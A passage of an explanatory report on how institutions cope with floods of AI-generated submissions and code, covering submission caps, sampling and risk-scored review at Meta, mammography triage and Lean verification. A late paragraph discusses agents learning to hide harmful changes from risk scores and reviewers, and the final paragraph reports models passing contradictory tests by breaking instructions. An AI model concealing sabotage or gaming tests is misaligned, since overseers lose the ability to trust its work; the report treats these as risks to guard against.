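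arXiv's rule requires only narrow evidence, so moderators don't have to judge the science. But an author can avoid the ban by deleting the chatbot's remarks and looking up the references. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

### Caps on what one person may submit

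Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to uploading two papers per calendar month. Boboris explains that the number of papers someone could write used to have an obvious practical limit, so moderators only had to restrict the few people far above it. With AI, nobody knows where that limit is. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its procedures. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv told The Insider that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

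Rejected papers count towards the limit of two, since moderators have to look at those too. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having different members upload papers.

Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, which was 1,789 more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The rise doesn't prove that the cap failed, since there might have been even more papers without it. STOC may also have contributed, because its call for papers required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before a deadline of 2 November. It received 1,665 papers, though many of those would have gone to arXiv anyway. A cap per person also doesn't limit how many people submit,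 and about 21,000 people uploading two papers each could produce October's total.

STOC limits each author to five papers. Its 99-member program committee worried that too many papers would make proper discussion impossible. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The actual number was slightly above that range and amounted to 17 papers per member, compared with eight for the usual 800 submissions.

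For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers and lets authors submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. The second rule is aimed at people who submit papers without helping to review. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

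Based on the 2026 numbers, neither limit could have cut submissions by much. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 papers. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, came from people who had submitted several such papers, and each of those people could still submit one. The organisers expect the group to be much larger for 2027, so the rule may have more effect than the 2026 numbers suggest. But ICLR still received three times as many papers as the year before.

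Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has also capped applications at six a year per lead investigator. It did so after finding that some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency can enforce a cap more easily than an open website can, because it knows who its applicants are and a grant application needs an institution's backing.

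### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. The committee is concerned that AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters, and that such authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require a listed author to be visible and give the talk.

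The requirement adds little work for reviewers, because they don't have to watch the videos. If the committee watched every 25-minute video once, it would take about seven hours per member. Reviewers may also reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. That could save a lot of time on a long proof, but it could also lead them to reject a correct and important result because its author explains things badly.

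In Achim's terms, the video is a new signal to replace the one lost when writing became easy. It works if explaining a proof is much harder for someone who doesn't understand it. A recording is a weak form of this test, because nobody can interrupt with a question, and an author can rehearse a script that a language model wrote. A live conversation would be harder to fake but would take up reviewers' time. STOC describes its new rules as experiments, and there are no results yet on whether the videos help reviewers distinguish authors who understand their proofs from those who don't.

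### Paying with money or with time

Economists tend to suggest a fee. In a version of Achim's model with two types of researcher, a fee that rises with a paper's scope can fully undo the damage once writing takes little enough effort, because the fee deters submissions as the effort of writing used to. A refundable deposit would be easier on authors who submit good work, though someone would still have to check each paper. If a journal kept a deposit of 200 only when a paper failed a basic check, an author with a 95% chance of passing would lose 10 on average, and one with a 20% chance would lose 160.

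Patent offices have long charged extra for large applications. Naito notes that the European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. When it introduced its excess-claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but hardly at all for length. The US patent office tried a stricter rule in 2007, limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

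Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, charges for several features at once. A computer counts things like claims, pages and references and divides each count by the median for past submissions in the field. The score is

S = ∏ max(1, xᵢ)^wᵢ

where xᵢ is the normalised count of feature i and wᵢ its weight. With weights of 1, an application with twice the usual claims, twice the usual pages and few references scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The few references don't lower the score, because any value below the median counts as 1. Multiplying makes sense when an examiner has to compare every claim with every reference. The institution also caps the total hours that reviewers work, so they keep enough time for each submission they open.

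Submissions that score too high, or exceed their author's allowance, need an extra step. In Naito's example, someone has to show identification at an office, wait there, and show it again. The wait might be two hours at the threshold, rising in proportion to the score, so an application at eight times the threshold would take 16 hours. Each of these submissions needs its own wait, so someone who generated 100,000 of them for almost nothing would still need a verified person to wait 100,000 times.

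Naito chose waiting over money because wealth varies far more than the number of hours people have in a day, which is the same for everyone. But he acknowledges that rich applicants can pay others to wait. If an application is worth 10,000 to the applicant, a person's time costs 30 an hour and the multiplier is 2, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the applicant. So the scheme would deter mass filings of little value but hardly affect a large company with a valuable patent. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting room as it stands, because it would be hard on disabled applicants and those in remote places. He offers it as proof that a barrier can work without anyone judging content. He would start with caps, the score and a limit on reviewers' hours.

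Nobody has tried the full scheme. In Naito's simulation, an institution that relies on hiring alone typically has more work than it can handle by year five, and the scheme delays this to year eight. The delay depends on how long the score keeps working. If applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, the scheme beats hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulated cases. Even when the scheme works, 50% of the review work requested in year ten typically exceeds the institution's capacity, compared with 82% under hiring alone.

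### Closing the channel

In 2025 the computer-science section of arXiv stopped taking survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. The Decoder reports that moderators had been receiving large numbers of these, many of them AI-generated. The rule shifts the work of reviewing them from moderators to journal and conference referees, who were already hard to find.

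Open-source maintainers can refuse outside submissions. Ronacher describes how the maintainers of Pi, a coding-agent project, automatically close pull requests from anyone they don't already trust and sometimes stop accepting outside contributions for a while. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written reports. The bounty paid outsiders for finding security flaws, so ending it removed a reason to send in speculative reports but also a reward for finding real flaws.

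When one channel closes, the work can still appear elsewhere. *Managing Verification Debt* describes how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once, covering 372 families of problems. They were at different stages of checking, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some. Caps on authors' submissions don't apply to a company that publishes on its own. Mathematicians now have a separate website, Hexagon, for AI-written "pre-preprints" that people have yet to check and understand.

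With a separate site for AI-assisted papers, readers at least know what they are getting. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that he now needs AI to pick out the best of each day's new papers. Machine-checked proofs can settle whether a result is right, but Buzzard complains that many of these papers explain the result so badly that people can't understand why it is right.

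### Who loses access

Newcomers lose the most from these restrictions. Until January 2026, a university email address was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, because fraudulent submissions were rising. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, but someone outside a university may not know anybody to ask. ICLR's organisers concede that many of the papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors were excellent, and that their limit will also hold back experienced researchers from other fields. The limit also gives newcomers a reason to offer a senior researcher "gift authorship" on work that person had no part in. This would make the author list less accurate, and it would add reviewing time only if the senior researcher actually reviews.

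AI has helped people who don't write English easily, and a ban would take that help away. Neither arXiv nor STOC bans it. Both ask authors to disclose substantial use and hold them responsible for the result. But STOC's video favours fluent speakers, and arXiv now requires an English version of every paper. Physics Today reports that the announcement of this requirement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, a record for arXiv. arXiv introduced the rule mainly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read and because papers in English reach more people. Machine translation makes the rule easier to follow, although authors may be unable to check the translation.

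Prolific authors who do honest work lose less. arXiv's cap still allows them 24 papers a year, and most have co-authors who can upload the rest. The cap affects a mathematician who works alone and finishes three papers in one month, but the third paper only has to wait until the next month. STOC lets authors ask the chair for an exception to any of its rules, which helps individuals but gives the chair more to review.

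These losses have to be weighed against what happens without limits. Naito argues that an applicant whose submission gets only nominal review has also lost access, because the institution no longer provides the examination it exists for. A newcomer with a good paper might be better off with one careful review than with five careless ones. ICLR's organisers believe the benefits of their limits outweigh the drawbacks for the great majority of authors, and they plan to share data on the results. Since ICLR's reviews are public, other researchers can check whether the reviews for 2027 were more thorough than those for 2026.

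## Can reviewers safely check only part of the output?

Caps and fees reduce the number of items that reach reviewers. An organisation that doesn't want to turn work away can instead have people examine only some of it. They can pick items at random, which shows how good the output is overall, or pick the ones most likely to do harm, which may stop some of the worst errors.

### Random samples and the rule of three

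Suppose a share p of all outputs is faulty, and a reviewer examines n of them chosen at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewer finds no faults, p is probably low, because a high p would make a clean sample unlikely. By convention, the highest p that remains plausible is the one that would give a clean sample 5% of the time:

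(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. So after n clean items, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use 3/n as the upper limit for the risk of a side effect when none of the n patients in a trial has it, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

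| Fault rate to rule out | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs, so a random sample of 299 with no faults rules out a 1% fault rate whether agents produced ten thousand items or ten million. At 48 minutes each, those 299 reviews take one person about 30 working days. Reviewers can therefore keep up with growing output by sampling, but not by reading everything.

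The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If reviewers catch only 60% of faults, ruling out a 1% fault rate takes 498 items with no faults found, instead of 299. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that a drug trial that finds no harm doesn't show that there is none, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Reviewers should therefore spend more time than usual on each sampled item.

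Factories use acceptance sampling, which the engineer Harold Dodge helped to develop in the 1920s, to check a batch without testing every item. An inspector tests a few items and accepts the whole batch if few enough are defective. The method suits products that testing destroys, because testing every item would leave none to sell. If the inspector tests 50 items and accepts the batch only if all 50 are good, a large batch with 1% defects passes 61% of the time, and one with 5% defects passes 8% of the time. A software team could treat a week of similar changes from one agent as a batch.

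An overall fault rate is less useful when it combines different kinds of work. If 2% of an agent's changes affect payments and a fifth of those are faulty, the faulty payment changes add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The team could correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of all changes are faulty and still have a serious problem with payments.

A random sample also gives little protection against a single disaster, even though it measures the overall quality of the output. If reviewers read 5% of changes, a change that would delete the customer database has a 95% chance of going unread. Even if there were 59 such changes, the sample would probably include only about three.

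### Scoring changes by risk

To protect against individual errors, reviewers have to look where errors are likely. Meta has published the most detail on how a company can do this, but in Meta (2022) it still insisted that people review every change "without exception".

Meta first developed its risk score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company holds back changes to avoid outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The older one uses about a dozen facts about a change, such as how many files it touches, whether earlier changes to those files caused severe faults, and how much its author has contributed before. The newer one is a language model that Meta trained on past changes. It estimates the probability of a severe fault from a change's title, test plan and code.

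Abreu and colleagues tested both on about 181,000 changes from 2023, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused severe faults:

| Share of changes flagged | Severe faults among them, older score | Severe faults among them, newer score |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 of 10,000 changes are harmful, people read 1,000 changes that include 12 of the harmful ones, and nobody reads the other 8. A random 10% would contain only two harmful changes on average. Harmful changes are also six times as common among the flagged changes as among all changes, which should make reviewers less likely to miss them.

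"Catching" here means only that the score flags the change. Reviewers still have to find the fault, and if they find 60% of the faults in what they read, they stop about 7 of the 20.

Risk-based review can still catch more than a quick look at everything. Suppose a reviewer has time to examine either half of the changes carefully or all of them in a hurry, and that careful review catches 60% of the harmful changes it covers and hurried review 40%. Carefully reviewing a random half would catch only 30% of all harmful changes. If the riskiest half contained 88.5% of them, as it did with Meta's newer risk score, carefully reviewing that half would catch 53%. At these detection rates, the riskiest half must contain more than two-thirds of the harmful changes for risk-based review to beat hurried review.

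In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues tested a similar score at Amazon's Prime Video. Their best model found 79% of risky changes while flagging only about 4% of all changes, much better than Meta's result. But their test was probably easier, because the risky changes came from the 40 software packages linked to the most incidents, and the testing method may have let the model use later changes to predict earlier ones. Abreu and colleagues avoided the second problem by training on older changes and testing on newer ones, as a company would have to in practice. Kurup and colleagues also found that the number of lines added or deleted was a poor guide to risk and that code complexity was a much better one. They intend the score to direct people's attention, not to make the decision for them.

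A warning may not make people review a change much more closely. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 of Meta's riskiest changes. For half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code, and it warned authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes, but active reviewing time rose by only about 1%. Authors also more often revised their changes until the risk score fell below the threshold. The trial did not measure whether there were fewer incidents.

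### How RADAR decides what people don't read

By 2026, Meta was using the score to let some changes skip human review. Over the previous year, the number of significant lines in each change merged by people had risen by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month by 51%. If both figures describe the same kind of change, each developer was producing about three times as much code as a year before. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

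Meta's response was RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, which works in stages:

1. RADAR sorts changes by authorship. Some come from people, some from AI agents, and some from simpler programs that apply a fixed transformation throughout the code.
2. Eligibility rules exclude whole categories. Open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law and anything that needs additional reviewers go to people. Meta's coding agent works from prewritten instructions for each type of task, such as deleting unused code. A task qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom rejected or reverted them. Each task also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
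3. The risk score has to be low enough. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people pass. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI sources and the safest 50% for agent tasks with a good record.
4. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as added tests, and signs of risk, such as a security flaw. It has to report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
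5. The change has to pass automated tests.
6. Changes from agents then land, Meta's word for merging, after a delay in which a person can still reject them. Authors of human-written changes can land them at once and have someone review them later. If a change meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review at all.

Fixed transformations can skip the risk score and the AI review, because someone has already approved the transformation itself. Parts of Meta can also set their own limits, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for changes from bots and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

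### What RADAR's safety record shows

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one-third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. These are good results for changes that mostly had no human reviewer before landing, but they don't show that RADAR reviews code fifty times as well as people do.

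RADAR handles changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the safest half of changes contained only 11.5% to 15.4% of the severe faults, depending on the score. A change in that half was about five to eight times less likely to cause a severe fault than one in the other half, before any AI reviewer had read it. Many of RADAR's limits are stricter than that cutoff, and it favours simple jobs such as removing dead code. Selection probably explains much of the difference between changes reviewed by RADAR and those reviewed by people, but the published data aren't enough to tell how much. Meta could find out by randomly sending some eligible changes to people and the rest through RADAR.

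The gap between the two results also suggests selection. The risk score is trained on incidents, not reverts, so choosing changes with low scores should reduce incidents more than reverts, and it did. According to a footnote, experts examined all of RADAR's incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is unclear. But experts can only guess in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

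The rates also divide by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, not the number it landed. If the changes it didn't land never went into use, they couldn't have caused incidents. Counting only landed changes would then raise RADAR's incident rate from 1/50 to about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and its revert rate from 1/3 to just over 1/2 of the rate for other changes.

Adams and colleagues also report that Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% without making RADAR less safe. They give safety figures only for the whole period, so readers can't compare safety before and after Meta relaxed the limit. There may also have been too few incidents for a useful comparison. If other changes still cause incidents at the 2023 rate for severe faults, a fiftieth of that rate would be about 18 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed. Even if the incident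 rate doubled after the limit changed, the increase would be hard to tell from chance.

The paper says that RADAR reduces the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. It may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77%. If it means that they take 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70%. The paper doesn't give the two medians, so the right figure is unknown. It also reports a 35% reduction in the time changes spend waiting for review and under review.

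### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast screening offers a better test of what risk-based review misses. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, in which researchers applied two methods to every examination. In the standard method, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, an AI system scored the examinations for risk and passed the 19,917 lowest-risk ones as normal without human reading. Two radiologists then read the remaining 11,384 with the system's help.

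The AI method cut the number of readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard method. It also recalled about 220 more women for further tests, too large an increase to meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than the standard method. Leaving images unread can't by itself find more cancers, so the gain probably came from the AI's help with the riskier images, and perhaps also from cancers being more common among the images the radiologists read.

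The unread examinations included 11 known cancers, about one in 1,800. The researchers knew about them only because radiologists had read the same images under the standard method. A clinic that used the AI method alone would have given those women a normal result. A random check of 300 unread examinations would have had only a 15% chance of including at least one of the 11. For a 95% chance, radiologists would have had to read about 4,700. The number of missed cancers may be higher, since both methods could have missed some.

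In a larger Swedish trial, MASAI, one or two radiologists read every examination, depending on the AI's risk score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This is good evidence that reviewers can save a lot of time without missing more cancers, but the trial doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the images with the lowest risk scores.

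Breast screening suits this approach unusually well. Radiologists look for the same disease in similar images, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. An organisation that uses AI to write software, reports and contracts has many more kinds of error to look for, and it may never learn about some of the errors it misses.

### When risk scores fail

An AI can't flag an item it never receives. In a British screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old IT error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI. If a system passes everything that lacks a warning, a failure like this lets thousands of items through unexamined. The system should instead send unscored items to a person.

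New kinds of error are also hard to predict. Meta's score is trained on past changes that caused faults, and Abreu and colleagues warn that it may get worse over time and need retraining. The shift to AI-written code could cause this. For example, the older score treats an author's experience as a sign of safety, but that experience may be a much weaker sign if an agent wrote the code and the author hardly looked at it.

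Percentile limits can hide this kind of drift. "The safest 50%" is always half of the changes, however dangerous they are. If all changes become twice as likely to cause incidents and the company keeps updating the percentiles, the same share passes, but the number of harmful changes that pass doubles. A limit based on the estimated probability of harm would let fewer changes through if the estimates rose with the actual risk.

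A clean record can also be weak evidence that a task is safe. By the rule of three, an agent task with 300 changes and no incidents could still have an incident rate as high as 1%, about six times the average rate of severe faults in Meta's 2023 data. Showing with 95% confidence that the task's rate is no higher than that average would take about 1,760 changes without an incident. RADAR requires a minimum number of landed changes for each task, but Adams and colleagues don't report that number.

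Changes that are each harmless can add up to harm. If 300 changes each make a program 0.1% slower, the program ends up 35% slower, although a reviewer could reasonably approve each one. Neither a random sample nor a risk score for individual changes would catch this. Someone has to measure the whole program and compare it with earlier versions.

The hardest errors to catch are those that an AI system has reason to hide. Developers often train agents by rewarding work that passes automated checks. If a low risk score counts as success, training may favour changes that get low scores, whether or not they are safe. Random checks are harder to evade because nobody can predict which changes a person will read. If reviewers read 5% of changes and an agent hides something harmful in 14 of them, they have about an even chance of opening at least one. They might still miss the harm, since in Larson's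 experience even careful reviewers generally fail to notice competent sabotage.

Teams can read the riskiest changes and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example, 8 of the 9,000 unread changes are harmful, and a random sample of 300 has a 24% chance of including at least one of them. If the score becomes less accurate and leaves 40 harmful changes unread, the chance rises to 74%. A small sample can therefore reveal a large drop in the score's accuracy, but it often misses a small one.

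### Undoing mistakes after release

Companies can accept more unread changes if they can limit and reverse the damage. In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a few users first and watches for problems. If a service with 10 million users starts with 1% of them, a fault that affects everyone reaches 100,000 people instead of 10 million. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 produces about 100 cases, enough to notice if the company is measuring the right thing. But a fault that affects one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of causing no cases in this stage.

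Meta sometimes accepts a plan for safe rollback (returning to the previous version when something goes wrong) instead of expert review. According to Paraspatki and colleagues, whoever wrote a high-risk change can clear the warning on it either by getting an expert's approval or by adding a rollback plan, such as a switch that turns the new code off.

Meta (2025) also reports that it landed over 10,000 changes during a major event in 2024, when a freeze would previously have blocked them, with "minimal production impact". The company doesn't define "minimal". If the changes came from the safest half and Abreu and colleagues' rates applied, they would have caused about four or five severe faults, compared with 17 at the average rate.

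Whether rollback is enough depends on how long it would take to find the faults beforehand. Suppose again that each review takes 48 minutes and finds 60% of faults. Reviewing the 1,000 flagged changes takes 800 hours and stops about seven harmful ones, which is 111 hours per harmful change stopped. Reviewing the other 9,000 takes 7,200 hours and stops about five, which is 1,500 hours each. If a typical incident takes 200 hours to reverse and repair, it makes sense to review the flagged changes and rely on rollback for the rest.

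This comparison no longer works when the damage is permanent. Rollback can restore old code, but it can't undo a leak of private messages, and it may not recover deleted data or a payment. Meta's score also estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe fault, not how bad the fault would be, so a change with a low score can still do enormous harm. An organisation therefore also needs to have someone check irreversible actions beforehand, even when the score is low.

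## Can machines take over the checking?

Naito's forecast that review work will outgrow review capacity assumes that people do the reviewing, but machines can already determine whether a formal proof is valid. They are less reliable at judging code, papers and the behaviour of other AI systems, where a wrong verdict can look right.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

In formal verification, somebody writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from theorems it has already accepted. A reader who trusts the kernel and understands the statement can therefore accept the theorem without reading the proof.

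Mathematicians seldom formalised new research, because translating a proof into a form a computer can check took so long. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per page for an undergraduate textbook and supposes that research takes 20 times as much effort. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, would take 132,800 person-hours to formalise, but OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even at the textbook rate the work would take one person over three years full-time.

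The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory open since 2008, shows how this works in practice. The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved that if such a polynomial has degree at most d and variance at least ε, then some bit has an influence of at least

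(ε/d)⁷

however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate a quantum algorithm on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value and repeating. For yes-or-no questions on most inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads.

Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, where he built a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The model produced the mathematics and the first draft of the paper. Lean's kernel checked the main results, and Turturean took responsibility for the paper's correctness. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, has written that he doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

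### What people still have to check

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean rechecked Turturean's proof. It also reports that, according to the project's documentation, a human reader still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture.

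Checking a theorem's statement takes some care. Turturean's main theorem uses bits with values −1 and 1 and halves each change before squaring it, so its "influence" is a quarter of Aaronson and Ambainis's for the same function. A corollary converts the result to the original definitions. A reader has to follow such conversions, but the statement and its definitions fit on about a page, while the paper is nearly 60 pages long.

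Users in the Lean community's chat archive suggest checking a doubtful proof for a changed theorem statement and extra axioms. Extra axioms matter because anything follows from a false assumption, and Lean will accept the deduction. *AI-Derived* makes this point about a result by its author, He, which a colleague's AI system formalised in six hours. The formal proof listed no assumptions, but it depended on a library of definitions and earlier results that He had to take on trust. A public benchmark on Lean's website accordingly splits the checking between people, who review each new problem before accepting it, and software, which verifies the solutions.

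The kernel also checks only the formal proof, which may differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When a user asked a chatbot to translate this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted the new proof, so the check did not reveal the error in the original.

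Something similar happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One lemma bounds the derivatives of a function by assuming control of four further derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem stands, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound has to check it by hand.

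Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any computational problem. This result is about all texts at once, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one page of definitions with its Lean version.

In December 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The results fill six papers of about 465 pages. The Lean proof covers only the existence of a counterexample and takes a different route from the companion paper. It leaves out other conclusions, including the claim that there are infinitely many distinct examples. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*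 reports that OpenAI did not run the Lean check when it added the work to its public collection, and that it has cautioned that some of the unformalised results may have problems. Before building on the existence claim, a topologist would need to see the Lean proof pass and check that it proves the intended statement. Relying on the other results means reading hundreds of pages or waiting for more Lean code. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) quotes the mathematician Paul Wedrich as saying that experts had only begun to study the details and that Lean seemed to have confirmed one of the constructions.

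### Correct but not understood

A valid proof may teach its readers nothing. STOC's video rule responds to that problem, and the quantum computing theorist Yuen describes facing it as a reader in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. In 2016 he proved a weaker form of a theorem, and he always meant to return to the stronger form. He presumed OpenAI's proof of the stronger form was correct before he had had time to look at it properly, partly because he had heard of a Lean formalisation.

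Because of Lean, people did not have to hunt for errors in the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but they still had to find out why the theorem is true. Physical Superintelligence shared the proof with four specialists. In *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain it in four main steps and connect each to earlier research. They accept a weaker bound to make the argument simpler, and they used Anthropic's public models to help them understand why the theorem holds. On the same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, which gives a different proof that needs only a special case of one inequality from Turturean's proof.

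This method can't check most work, because nobody can write down exactly what a good contract or treatment plan is. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software because programs can verify the outputs and errors show up quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work.

### Tests and the intent behind them

Software teams can write precise specifications, but most rely on tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with what the team expects. If the tests are good enough, a reviewer can examine the specification and the tests instead of the code, and judge whether the team has asked for the right thing.

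In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes Centaur, a processor design company that worked this way long before AI agents. It didn't review code by default. When Luu left in 2013, Centaur had about 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines running tests day and night, and it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new random tests, and the rest reran old tests that had found a bug.

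Random tests do well because each one explores something new. If one input in 10,000 triggers a bug, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

or 90% for a thousand inputs and practically zero for a million. Running one fixed test a million times finds the bug only if somebody happened to pick the right input.

The hard part of automated checking is recognising a wrong answer, since nobody can write down a million expected results by hand. Testers instead state properties that every result must have. A sorting program, for example, must return its items in order. But a program that always returns an empty list passes that test. The tester must also require that every original item comes back, and a reviewer of specifications has to notice when such a requirement is missing.

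Thorough testing takes a lot of labour. Luu estimates that Centaur spent 55% of its effort on testing and could have put 2.2 times as much effort into development if it had done no testing. He argues that the method also works for ordinary software, and says he has yet to find a kind where it fails. This is one engineer's experience, and Centaur's testers were career specialists.

Luu finds that language models are still bad at testing software unless somebody directs them. A random tester that a model writes often finds serious bugs within minutes but misses basic cases that a person would have covered in a hurried attempt. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, describes model-written tests as just thorough enough to get a feature through human review. Luu hasn't managed to build a fully automatic loop that keeps software from degrading, and his loops need either occasional human input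 or feedback from real use, such as support tickets.

Tests written by people leave gaps too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examined AI fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests for real bugs, and found that 7.8% of them failed other tests written by the projects' own developers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to review fixes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected about half, some because the code was poor and others because the fix broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

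Models can also satisfy a test without doing the task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version of the benchmark. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and clearer instructions lowered such rates, so the figure is a poor guide to how often newer models do this in ordinary use. It does show that a passed test is weak evidence if the test contradicts the instructions.

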